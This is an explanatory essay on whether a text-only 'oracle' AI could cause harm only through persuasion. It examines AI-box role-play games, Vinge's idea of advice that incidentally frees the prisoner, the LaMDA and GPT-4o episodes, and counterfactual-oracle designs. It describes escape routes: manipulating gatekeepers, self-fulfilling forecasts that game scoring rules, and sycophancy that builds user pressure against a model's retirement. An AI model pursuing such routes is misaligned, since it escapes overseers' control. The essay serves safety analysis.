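# Whether a text-only AI system must persuade humans in order to cause harm

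## The claim that a confined AI can do harm only by persuading its readers

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. People read its text answers and decide what to do with them. The idea appeals to designers because it seems to offer the knowledge of a very capable machine without giving the machine any means of acting for itself. According to an old argument, a system that can produce only text is dangerous only to the extent that it can persuade its readers to do things. Whether that is true depends on what counts as persuasion and on what readers actually do with the answers.

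### Oracles and boxes

LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI*, hosted on a forum where much of the early discussion took place, credits the name "oracle AI" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An oracle is a kind of AI system. Boxing is a way to confine a system by running it on an isolated computer whose only outlet is a restricted channel, usually text shown to a human. The gatekeeper is the person who reads that text and could give the system more access.

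Boxing an AI is different from building it as an oracle, though Arbital's *Oracle*, from a reference site on AI alignment, notes that people sometimes equate the study of oracles with the study of boxed oracles. Engineers could box a system built to run a factory to inspect it before connecting it to anything. A public chatbot with no tools, accounts or code execution works as an oracle even though nobody has boxed it. It communicates only through text, and it has a great many readers rather than one trained gatekeeper. The argument about persuasion still applies to the chatbot because that argument depends on the output being text, not on where the hardware is.

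Confinement to text looked attractive because it removes most of the ways a capable agent might do damage. A machine without motors, network access or a bank account cannot move, hack or buy anything. Any remaining harm has to pass through a person, who can take a week over a page, show it to colleagues or throw it away. Confinement also depends little on alignment research, the attempt to give AI systems the goals their designers intend, since a sound box would hold a system whatever its goals. A confined system could still provide much of the benefit of an unconfined one, because a proof, a diagnosis or a drug design is text. A 2012 paper on oracles by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom concluded, in LessWrong's summary, that they are probably safer than unconfined systems.

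The hope is still current. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes it as the hope that a system which only reports what it believes will not acquire the drive to reshape the world, which is what makes goal-directed agents dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes its approach from older work on how to contain a superintelligence once it exists. It proposes training the AI inside the box from the start, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences about outcomes.

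Every version of the design allows the confined system some output, because a system with no output would be useless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) states that even a question-answering system can be viewed as an agent that acts indirectly, because its answers inform the decisions of users, who act in the world.

### From helpful advice to persuasion

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, objected to confinement before any system existed that could test his objection. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he was replying to Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology. Drexler had argued that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and then examine and use their results safely. Vinge thought physical confinement impractical in principle. He asked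 readers to imagine themselves locked in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that, within some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free".

Nobody in this story argues for the prisoner's release. The masters want advice and follow what they get because they expect it to help them. The prisoner's freedom is a side effect, and the masters need never consider whether to let anyone out. Vinge puts the advice in quotation marks, which leaves open whether it is sound or only looks sound. In *Technological Singularity*, the slightly changed magazine version, Vinge (1993) wrote only of "a way to escape", which could mean persuasion or some other method.

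Later discussion focused on persuasion. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, published a short dialogue about the box. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single channel to the programmers, so that the AI could not get out "until we were convinced it was safe". The other replies that an AI smarter than its keepers would convince them to release it, because "Humans are not secure". Both speakers assume that the AI must convince its gatekeeper to get out, and they disagree only about whether a determined gatekeeper could resist. Yudkowsky later staged the dispute as a role-playing game.

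Yudkowsky did not commit himself to that assumption. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* gives the standard reply as being that a superintelligence will simply persuade you to release it, unless it does something "even more creative". If that reply is right, persuasion is sufficient for an escape. The comforting claim is that persuasion is necessary, and neither claim implies the other. Someone confident of always being able to say no must also assume that persuasion is necessary, because refusing requests doesn't protect anyone from harm the AI can cause without making one.

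Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, gave a longer list of dangers. They point out that even a perfectly boxed AI can affect the world through its answers. It might trick or persuade its controllers into giving it more control, through social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail or bribery. It might also give answers that subtly change the world in ways that eventually lead to its release. Only this last danger, which is Vinge's helpful advice again, fits badly with the claim that a confined AI can do harm only by persuading its readers.

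### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system's only output is text.
2. Text does nothing until someone reads it.
3. A reader does something harmful because of the text only if the text has persuaded the reader to do it.
4. So the system can cause harm only by persuading a reader.

Premise 1 is a stipulation about engineering. It holds for any system with a text-only interface, and it stops holding when someone connects the system to tools. Premise 2 is close to a truism about words on a screen. Together they yield a weak conclusion: harm needs a reader who acts. (A text can also distress its reader without the reader doing anything, but the argument concerns harm that comes about through action.)

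The strong conclusion (line 4) is that the text can cause harm only through a reader it has persuaded. Premises 1 and 2 establish that harm requires a reader to act on the text, but they don't cover why readers act. The conclusion therefore also needs premise 3, which is that whenever a reader's acting on the text causes harm, the text has persuaded that reader.

The difference between the weak and strong conclusions matters to anyone designing safeguards. The weak conclusion implies that safeguards should control who sees the answers and what those people are able to do. The strong conclusion also implies that safeguards should target persuasion. If harm always requires persuasion, a laboratory can choose gatekeepers who are hard to persuade, train them to notice manipulation, or measure how persuasive a model is and relax if the score is low. If premise 3 is false, a model with no skill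 at persuasion could still do damage through a text-only interface. A stubborn gatekeeper would be little help, since stubbornness matters only when people feel pushed.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and trust

Persuasion is using words to change what readers believe or are willing to do, honestly or not. Manipulation is persuasion that deceives readers or bypasses their judgement instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. Acting on trust is following an answer because of its source rather than an argument for it.

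An invented case shows the differences. A hospital pharmacist asks an oracle what dose of a drug to give a patient. The oracle's answer is far too high, and the pharmacist dispenses it. The patient comes to the same harm in every version:

- Persuasion by reasons: the pharmacist doubts the figure, the oracle sets out a calculation from the patient's weight and kidney function, and the pharmacist works through it, misses the error and comes round.
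- Manipulation: the oracle writes that the patient has minutes to live and that a competent pharmacist would have acted already, and the pharmacist panics and stops checking.
- Deception: the oracle supports the figure with a clinical trial that never took place.
- Acting on trust: the oracle prints a number and nothing else, and the pharmacist dispenses it because the last few hundred answers were right.

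*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, nests the first three labels inside one another. It defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and the person's autonomy, and deception as manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes influencing people without their full awareness or understanding from giving them honest arguments that lead them to endorse a new belief as their own, but it treats the line as hard to apply. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts the rival accounts into those that see manipulation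 as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure. It points out that guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss, which counts against defining manipulation as hidden influence.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead treats persuasion and deception as alternatives. A persuader behaves as though the claim it promotes is true, and a deceiver does not, even if the deceiver never tells a lie. On that usage, premise 3 would fail as soon as an oracle deceived anyone. But the argument's defenders were worried about deceit from the start, so it is fairer to count deception as persuasion. Threats and bribes should count too. Philosophers usually distinguish coercion from manipulation, but an oracle that blackmails its gatekeeper still uses words to change what the gatekeeper is willing to do.

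Acting on trust is different. The pharmacist who acted on the bare number was willing to follow the oracle before asking, and the answer only supplied the figure. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) similarly observes that accepting someone's testimony is not a conscious process of reasoning, yet is unlikely to be a form of manipulation.

Trust is sometimes, but not always, a part of persuasion. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) cites a classic account from psychology that lists the communicator's trustworthiness among the things that make persuasion work. An oracle might also give hundreds of good answers so that readers will believe the next one, and building trust in order to exploit it is manipulation. But trust also comes from a good record, a familiar brand or an employer's instruction to use the tool, and in those cases no text has persuaded anyone.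 A rough test is to ask what the reader would have done with a different answer. The trusting pharmacist would have dispensed half the dose just as readily if the oracle had printed that, whereas the pharmacist who worked through the calculation had accepted one figure in particular and would have needed new reasons to accept another.

### A definition that makes the claim true

Some definitions of persuasion are too broad to allow for this distinction. Burtell and Woodside count any change an AI system makes to its users' beliefs as persuasion, whether or not anyone intended it. They leave out intent because a system can change people's minds without its designers meaning it to, and because it is hard to say whether the system itself "intended" anything. Their definition suits a survey of AI's influence on society, but it also implies that a program persuades a passenger when it correctly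 tells them the time of the next train.

Under that definition, premise 3 means that readers do harm because of a text only if the text has changed their beliefs. Hardly anything could count against this, because people who act on an answer have nearly always learned something from it. If "persuasion" covers every effect that text has on a reader, nothing could count against the premise at all. The strong conclusion is then true by definition, but it means no more than the weak one, that harm needs a reader who acts. All four pharmacists then count as persuaded, including the one who read only a number, and a laboratory would not have helped that pharmacist by training its staff to resist manipulation. The claim sounds reassuring only if "persuasion" has its everyday meaning of winning someone over, and with that meaning premise 3 needs support.

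### How the third premise could fail

Understood in the everyday way, premise 3 is a generalisation about readers, and there are several ways for it to be false.

Readers may follow answers on trust, as the last pharmacist did.

A reader may already want to cause harm and lack only the knowledge to do it. A plain, accurate answer is then enough. Bengio and colleagues exclude such deliberate misuse from their safety argument, which concerns dangers arising from the predictor itself. A defender of premise 3 could likewise restrict the claim to harms that an AI system causes in pursuit of its own goals. This would exclude the case of the malicious reader but not that of Vinge's prisoner, who has a goal and achieves it through advice that the masters were glad to have.

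An answer may also change the thing it predicts. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle gives a probability of 0.1, the startup gets little money and effort, and 0.1 becomes correct; if it gives 0.9, the startup gets plenty of both, and 0.9 becomes correct. Either forecast would be accurate, and neither contains an argument, yet the choice between them largely determines what happens to the company. Heitzig accepts this influence, since people consult an oracle to be "informed, and hence moved", but he wants to remove the oracle's freedom to choose among several answers that would each come true.

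Finally, the text may go to a program that runs it as code or passes it to other software as an instruction. Such a program has no beliefs for the text to change. This case makes premise 2 false if "someone" must be a person, and premise 3 false if a program can count as a reader.

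## People who took a machine's side: the AI-box games, LaMDA and GPT-4o

The first tests of whether a confined AI could persuade someone to release it were role-play, because in 2002 no AI system could hold a serious conversation for two hours.

### The rules of the game

At the end of Yudkowsky's dialogue about sealed hardware, the speaker who trusts the box insists that he can always just say no. The other speaker offers to play the AI in a private chat and pay him $10 if he holds out. Yudkowsky then played this game against real opponents. He wanted to prove certain people wrong, and on 7 July 2002 he described them to a mailing list. They planned to keep an AI confined until it convinced them that it was friendly, and they could not imagine anything that even a transhuman AI could say to convince them against their will.

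One player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, and they exchange text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may decide in advance to refuse, and may resist with logic, illogic or by dropping out of character. The AI player may lie, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. Afterwards, the players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more. Yudkowsky wrote down most of these rules after his second game. The first two games had only the secrecy rule and the two-hour minimum, though he reports that he followed the later rules for the AI player in both.

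Several rules favour the AI player. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, cannot consult friends and alone decides whether to release the AI. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed. The AI player also decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs on something the AI has supplied.

The definition of winning is much stricter. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper "really, voluntarily" lets the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI does not count. Persuading the gatekeeper to accept a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device, or to allow the AI a limited internet connection, does not count either, even though Yudkowsky says a real AI could obviously use either one to escape. The protocol also excludes the possibility that, if security were lax, a real AI might persuade a night janitor with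 a mobile phone to help it.

A gatekeeper can therefore take the blueprint, build the device, refuse to release the AI for two hours and still win. The games test whether persuasion is sufficient for an escape, but not whether it is necessary, because every other route counts as a failure for the AI. Yudkowsky knew this, but he was answering people who said that nobody could talk them into releasing an AI. One of the variants he suggested for other players also lets the AI win by getting a Trojan horse accepted, with a third party reading the chat to judge.

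### Who let the AI out

Yudkowsky played against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, offering them $10 and $20 respectively if they held out. Both released him. The rules page lists only those two games, but in *Shut up and do the impossible!* Yudkowsky reports three more, for a total of three wins and two losses. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could get out, and he accepted after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first of these games, lost the next two and stopped because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

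The most persistent of the later players was Tuxedage, a LessWrong member who lost a first game as the AI in January 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports one win for Tuxedage as gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage then lost two more games as the AI, for which the gatekeepers paid $300 each and would have owed $750 if they had released the AI. After later beating another anonymous gatekeeper, Tuxedage gave the overall record as three wins and three losses. That includes the win as gatekeeper, so Tuxedage won two of five games as the AI.

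Others played once and wrote about it. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes being certain of beating a housemate called Ra, then giving in after well over two hours. In *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, Double describes playing the AI and forfeiting to a gatekeeper called DaemonicSigil. Neither game was played for money.

| AI player | Gatekeeper | Outcome |
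|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | Released |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | Released |
| Yudkowsky | Three gatekeepers at high stakes | Released once, then held twice |
| Tuxedage | First opponent | Held |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Held |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Released |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | Held |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | Held |
| Tuxedage | Another anonymous player | Released |
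| Ra | Datawitch | Released |
| Double | DaemonicSigil | AI player forfeited |

The gatekeeper released the AI in six of these thirteen games. Players tend to write up surprising games, so this fraction can't be used to estimate how often gatekeepers lose. In the comments on Datawitch's account, one reader recalled winning "with ease" as gatekeeper in about 2015, and another, who had also won, wondered how many such wins go unreported because everyone expected them. Two readers offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could persuade them to release the AI. Tuxedage, who had an incentive to make the AI's part look strong, wrote in 2013 that gatekeepers should win by default and that the exceptions were anomalies.

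Some gatekeepers never came close to releasing the AI. *AI-box experiment*, a wiki entry critical of the games, quotes Russell Wallace, a gatekeeper who beat Yudkowsky. Wallace took the question of release seriously throughout, "but at no point was I on the verge of doing it".

Other winners were less sure of themselves afterwards. Alexei, who had complained that it was "not that hard to say no", put Tuxedage's chances against him at 2% before they played. After the game he put Tuxedage's chances against an average person at 80%, and concluded that failing to think of an argument that would move you is a terrible way to estimate whether one exists. Tuxedage's anonymous opponent in the next game answered the same two questions with less than 1% and 90%. These are the impressions of people who had just spent hours under pressure and had paid to play, and Tuxedage raised the possibility that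 they were justifying the purchase.

### How much the games prove

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He was disputing the claim that no words could ever persuade a determined gatekeeper, and a single counterexample is enough to refute it. Anecdotes can't show how often such persuasion would work or on whom, which takes controlled experiments like those researchers later ran on chatbots.

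Even the refutation holds only if the release was genuine, and the secrecy rule makes that hard to check. Yudkowsky explained the rule on 9 July 2002 by saying he did not want readers to look over a transcript and decide that they would not have been convinced by *that*. This is a fair reason, because a different gatekeeper would have faced a different approach. Datawitch defends the rule because the conversation was private and the players said things they would never have said in public.

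But secrecy also hides any cases in which a gatekeeper gave way for reasons that would not apply to a real box. A gatekeeper who cares about AI risk might agree to announce a release because the news would make others take the risk seriously. Yudkowsky denies having bribed anyone or broken the spirit of the game, and he points out that the gatekeeper, not the AI player, has to announce the result. Neither point rules out a gatekeeper sincerely deciding to lose for the sake of the cause. For some of Tuxedage's games, other people read the logs and confirmed that both sides had followed the rules, which is good evidence that the games took place but does not establish why the losing gatekeepers gave way.

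The players were also self-selected. For his first games, Yudkowsky accepted only opponents who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. They suited his argument but were not representative of other people. The wiki entry's criticism is that he beat his own followers and lost to outsiders. His account of the later games only partly fits this, because he says the people offering large sums seemed curious rather than sincerely convinced that the box would hold. The stakes and the type of opponent changed together, so nobody can tell from five games which made the difference.

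No stake that two hobbyists can agree on reproduces a real gatekeeper's choice, and both small and large stakes distort the game. With $10 or nothing at stake, a gatekeeper who types the words of release knows that they won't free a real superintelligence. With thousands of dollars at stake, the gatekeeper has a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with the story, and will keep refusing even if the character in the story ought to agree. A real gatekeeper would have far more to lose from a mistaken release, and might also have far more to gain from a justified one.

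The argument for taking the games seriously anyway is that the AI player was handicapped. An ordinary person played the superhuman persuader, with a couple of hours to win over an opponent who was forewarned and free to ignore every argument. If that sometimes works, a more capable system with months to talk should do better. Datawitch adds that guarding a real AI would mean doing this for eight hours a day as a job, but claims only that the wins are "weak evidence", which seems right. The inference holds to the extent that the wins came from skill at persuasion, and fails to the extent that gatekeepers gave way because nothing was really at risk. It also reveals little about real boxes whose keepers can stop reading, ask a colleague or switch the machine off, all of which the games' rules forbid.

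Asked later whether releasing Tuxedage still seemed right, SoundLogic said no, "after a fair bit of thought", and compared the decision to a phase that had lasted for some time and then passed. This is a further difficulty with relying on a gatekeeper's considered judgement, because even persuasion that wears off within days would be enough if opening the box cannot be undone.

An obvious remedy is to have more than one gatekeeper. Yudkowsky's standard rules exclude this, but his list of variants includes a committee that must agree unanimously or by majority. It also includes a weaker arrangement in which the members are supposed to act only together, but each can physically release the AI and the AI can speak to each in secret. Adding members gives the AI more chances to get out if any of them can open the box alone, but more people to persuade if all must consent. How much protection the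 need for unanimous consent adds depends on how far the members' weaknesses coincide. A committee that votes only on release also does nothing about the blueprint, which its members may all be pleased to accept.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Two decades after the first AI-box game, Google engineer Blake Lemoine had a role similar to the gatekeeper's, but with a real AI system. He worked in the company's Responsible AI organisation and had signed up to test whether LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), Google's system for building chatbots, produced discriminatory or hateful language. Tiku (2022) reported in the Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that Lemoine began testing in the autumn of 2021. While discussing religion with LaMDA, he noticed that its replies touched on its rights and personhood, and he decided to press further.

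The exchange that mattered most to Lemoine was about Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which tells robots to protect their own existence unless that conflicts with obeying or protecting humans. Lemoine objected that the law makes robots into slaves, and LaMDA asked how a butler differs from a slave. When Lemoine replied that a butler is paid, LaMDA said it needed no money because it was an AI. Lemoine told Tiku that this apparent awareness of its own needs was what "led me down the rabbit hole".

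In April 2022 Lemoine sent senior Google executives a document entitled *Is LaMDA Sentient?*. A version of it presents an interview from March and urges that LaMDA's "argument at least deserves to be examined". Two Google executives looked into the claim and dismissed it. Lemoine invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he regarded as unethical conduct at Google. SFist's *Google engineer claims AI chatbot has a soul, gets put on leave* (2022) cites a New York Times report that he had also given documents to a US senator's office, though these concerned alleged religious discrimination. Google put him on paid leave on 6 June for breaking its confidentiality policy. Before losing access to his account, he wrote to a mailing list of 200 colleagues that LaMDA was sentient and asked them to take good care of it, but nobody replied.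 He published the interview on 11 June.

The story of the lawyer rests almost entirely on Lemoine's word. Lodewick (2022), in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, reports that Lemoine insisted he had not hired anyone. He said that LaMDA had asked for an attorney, that he had invited one to his house, and that after a conversation LaMDA "chose to retain his services". Lemoine also said that the lawyer began making filings and that Google responded with a cease-and-desist letter, but Google denied sending one. By his account, threats from major firms later scared the lawyer into backing off.

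Google dismissed Lemoine on 22 July, according to a Reuters report carried in Israel Hayom's *Google fires engineer who claimed company's AI chatbot 'sentient'* (2022). In a statement printed in full in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, the company called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said it dismissed him for persistently breaching employment and data security policies. LaMDA gained worldwide publicity and, if Lemoine is right, a few weeks of legal representation, but it gained no new access or recognised status, and control of it did not change.

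Under Yudkowsky's rules, this would count as a clear win for the gatekeeper, since nobody let anything out. Yet a text conversation had led Lemoine, an employee with inside access, to publish company material and lobby officials, and he lost his job over it. The damage was limited because he could talk to LaMDA but had no authority to release it, and his superiors, who had read his evidence, were not convinced. This was the safer form of the committee arrangement, though it came from Google's ordinary company hierarchy rather than a plan for containing AI.

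### Persuasion without a persuader

Whether LaMDA persuaded Lemoine depends partly on whether persuasion needs an aim. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's work on AI ethics, wrote that systems like LaMDA do not develop intent and are instead "modeling how people express communicative intent in the form of text strings" (quoted in Engadget). If persuasion has to be directed at changing someone, as Akbulut and colleagues define it, LaMDA may have persuaded nobody. The butler exchange is a clear example of persuasion if no aim is needed, because Lemoine gave up a view after reading LaMDA's replies.

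His wider belief in LaMDA's personhood is a harder case, because he supplied so much of it himself. He told Tiku that he had reached the conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and had then tried to prove it by experiment. In the transcript that e-flux (2022) reprinted, he raises the subject by saying he assumes LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it is sentient. He asks whether that is true, and LaMDA replies with an enthusiastic yes. Language models trained on human dialogue tend to continue a conversation in the direction the other speaker has set, so the answer mostly reflects how he asked the question.

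When Lemoine invited Tiku to try the system, she asked a more neutral question: whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It answered no and described itself as an AI-powered dialogue agent. Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like a person, so it had assumed she wanted a robot. The pharmacist example in the previous section suggested asking what a reader would have done with a different answer. In this case the system did give a different answer, and Lemoine kept his belief. By then the system was no longer persuading him, although its earlier replies had helped to convince him.

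Intent matters less for safety than it first seems. An AI without a plan will not save its best argument for the employee who can release it, or hide its purpose until the right moment. That makes LaMDA much less dangerous than the prisoner in Vinge's house. But Lemoine acted whether or not LaMDA intended him to, and a laboratory that looked only for scheming systems would have had no warning of his actions.

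### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Three years later, a large number of users without inside access fought for GPT-4o. OpenAI had released the model in May 2024, and many people came to value its warm manner, which came partly from training on what users liked. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training of this kind can produce a model that people grow attached to, even if no human or machine set out to win their loyalty.

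On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the models that ordinary ChatGPT users could choose. Users protested at once on Reddit and X, many under the slogan "keep4o". Some had built their work around the model, while others wrote about it as a friend or companion they had lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed different from and stronger than their attachment to earlier technology, and that withdrawing models so suddenly had been a mistake.

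GPT-4o was not a text-only system by then, since ChatGPT could search the web and speak aloud, but these tools played no part in its return. Only OpenAI could restore the model, which made it the gatekeeper, yet GPT-4o did not have to persuade anyone there. Paying customers who had grown fond of the model through conversation did so instead, by complaining and threatening to cancel their subscriptions. The box games leave out this kind of pressure from other people. A gatekeeper trained to resist an AI's arguments would have had no defence against it, and no obvious reason to want one, because listening to customers is usually good practice.

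The GPT-4o campaigners had more mixed motives than Lemoine, who wanted Google to treat LaMDA as a person whose consent counted. Some users spoke of GPT-4o in similar terms, but many wanted a product they had paid for, and a company can restore a product without accepting any claim about the software's interests. The campaigners obtained continued access for subscribers. The model received no new powers, and OpenAI kept control of the servers it ran on.

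OpenAI controlled whether GPT-4o stayed available, and this decided the outcome. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, though for a service of ChatGPT's size that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. It also said that their feedback had shaped the personality settings of the newer models. Users protested again, and some objected that fifteen days was too little notice. This time OpenAI did not give way, and it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT as scheduled, six months after the users' campaign had brought it back.

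## Oracle designs meant to stop answers from influencing readers

The AI players in the box games could write whatever they liked, and the gatekeepers had to resist persuasion. Researchers have looked for oracle designs that rely less on readers' resistance. Some limit what an oracle can write, and others set its rewards so that it gains nothing by influencing the people who read its answers.

### Short answers and short conversations

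Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed many such limits in *Thinking Inside the Box*, their 2012 paper on oracles. They thought an oracle's fastest way to power would be social engineering, or manipulating the people around it. They warned that an advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world", a line quoted in Sarma and Hay's *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017). Altruistic keepers would be as vulnerable as greedy ones, because the oracle could promise an end to poverty, war and disease. It could also guess each person's weaknesses and exploit rivalries between institutions.

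The 2012 paper therefore recommends short answers and no long conversations. Sarma and Hay's list of controls includes restricting the oracle to "yes" and "no", and resetting it after every question so that it cannot influence someone over several sessions. Throttling, which limits how much text reaches the reader and how fast, makes sense if persuasion takes many words and enough time. The experiments in the next section test this by shortening and slowing a chatbot's messages.

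Throttling makes persuasion harder, but a short answer also leaves out the reasons, so readers have little to go on except trust. The hospital pharmacist, for example, followed a bare number. Two other precautions in the 2012 paper help with this: preferring questions whose answers people can check, and preferring answers whose effects they can reverse. Reversibility limits the damage from a bad answer whatever made people follow it.

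Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did not think such limits would remove an oracle's influence. They conceded that even a series of "undetermined" replies could steer research. Scientists who keep getting that reply about one approach will tend to try another, so an oracle that could choose when to give it would have some influence over what they discover, and the record would contain no manipulative arguments.

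### One answer that frees the oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke built a mathematical model that assumes the worst about how good an AI might become at manipulation and how careful its readers would be, rather than trying to estimate either. In the model, someone asks the oracle a question and it picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode uneventfully, but at least one, called e, eventually leads to the oracle's release. Release earns the highest possible reward, so any intelligent oracle will output e, whatever the question.

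The model does not specify how e works. It might be a plea, a threat, or sound advice with a side effect that nobody notices. A safeguard that holds in this model therefore does not depend on text doing harm only through persuasion, and it must hold even if the gatekeeper is glad to follow the answer.

Switching the oracle off for good before anyone reads its answer would make escape pointless, since the oracle could no longer collect a reward for it. But the oracle would also have no reason to give a useful answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs that keep the oracle useful. The counterfactual design changes the circumstances in which the oracle is rewarded, and the low-bandwidth design changes which answers it can give.

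### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. Usually, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down as soon as it answers, and people then read the answer. Occasionally, the surrounding system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rorke call an erasure. An automated grader later compares the hidden answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

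The grader needs a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting the true expected value of some quantity. A common one is the squared error with a minus sign, −(F − o)², where F is the quantity and o is the forecast. Suppose a company's profit will be either 4 or 8, with equal chances. A forecast of 6 is always off by 2 and scores −4. A forecast of 8 is exactly right half the time and off by 4 the other half, which averages −8. In general:

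expected score = −(expected value of F − o)² − variance of F

The variance measures how unpredictable F is. If the forecast has no effect on F, the forecaster cannot change the variance, so its best policy is to report the expected value, which makes the first term zero.

Let I_E be 1 if the erasure E happens and 0 if it does not, and let S be the scoring rule. The oracle's reward is then:

R = I_E · S(F, o)

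The oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by the expected score when one happens. The answer does not affect the probability of an erasure, and it cannot affect F during an erasure because nobody reads it. The task is therefore an ordinary forecasting problem, and the best answer is o = E(F | E), the expected value of F given that the answer goes unread.

The output e no longer earns a high reward. If people read it, the oracle has already shut down with no reward, and if an erasure happens, only the grader sees it and scores it as a bad forecast. This protects better than training gatekeepers to resist manipulation, because it works against every kind of influence at once. But it requires a grader that the oracle cannot manipulate and an oracle that pursues only this reward.

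### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An oracle with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with 26 fictional companies, whose profits would range from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a forecast. When a forecast is published, investors and consumers respond to it, and the company's actual profit becomes 0.7 times what it would otherwise have been plus 0.6 times the forecast. A small neural network learned to forecast the profits, receiving feedback only when its forecast was erased before anyone saw it.

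Its error fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the published ones. If a company would make a profit of 6 when nobody reads the forecast, the correct counterfactual forecast is 6. Once people read that forecast, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, which is 30% more.

Someone might prefer a forecast that is still right after publication. Using each resulting profit as the next forecast brings the two numbers closer together:

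| Published forecast | Resulting profit |
|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 8.88 | 9.53 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

The paper does not give the figure of 10.5, but it follows from the paper's formula. If x is both the forecast and the profit, then x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x, so 0.4x = 4.2 and x = 10.5. An oracle that published this forecast would be exactly right, and it would have raised the company's profit 75% above the undisturbed level of 6 without arguing for anything. The investors' trust made the forecast accurate, so they would not have been foolish to believe it.

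In this example, only one forecast would be accurate once given, so an accurate oracle cannot choose how to influence the company. For Heitzig's startup founder, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would both have been accurate once given, so an oracle could choose between them.

There is some experimental evidence that people adapt to an AI's predictions about them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) used the choice from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A player takes either one closed box or that box plus another, and the closed box holds a large prize only if a predictor expected the player to take it alone. When an AI arbitrarily kept predicting that people would take both boxes, more of them did so over time, which made its predictions more accurate. When it kept predicting one box, its accuracy stayed fairly stable. The prediction also determined what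 was in the closed box, so people may have been reacting to disappointing winnings as well as to the AI's authority.

### Paying for accuracy when people read the answers

A simpler design would drop the erasures and reward the oracle for the accuracy of the answers that people read. But the theory of proper scoring rules mostly assumes that forecasts do not affect outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper that states this assumption explicitly. If forecasts do affect outcomes, a forecaster can influence the variance in the formula and raise its score by making the world more predictable.

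Suppose that a shop's chance of closing this year is 30% plus half of whatever chance the oracle publishes, because suppliers who read the forecast lose confidence in the shop. A forecast of 60% is then accurate, and its average squared error is 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the real chance to 80% but lowers the average squared error to 0.20, so the oracle gets a better score for an inaccurate forecast that does more harm.

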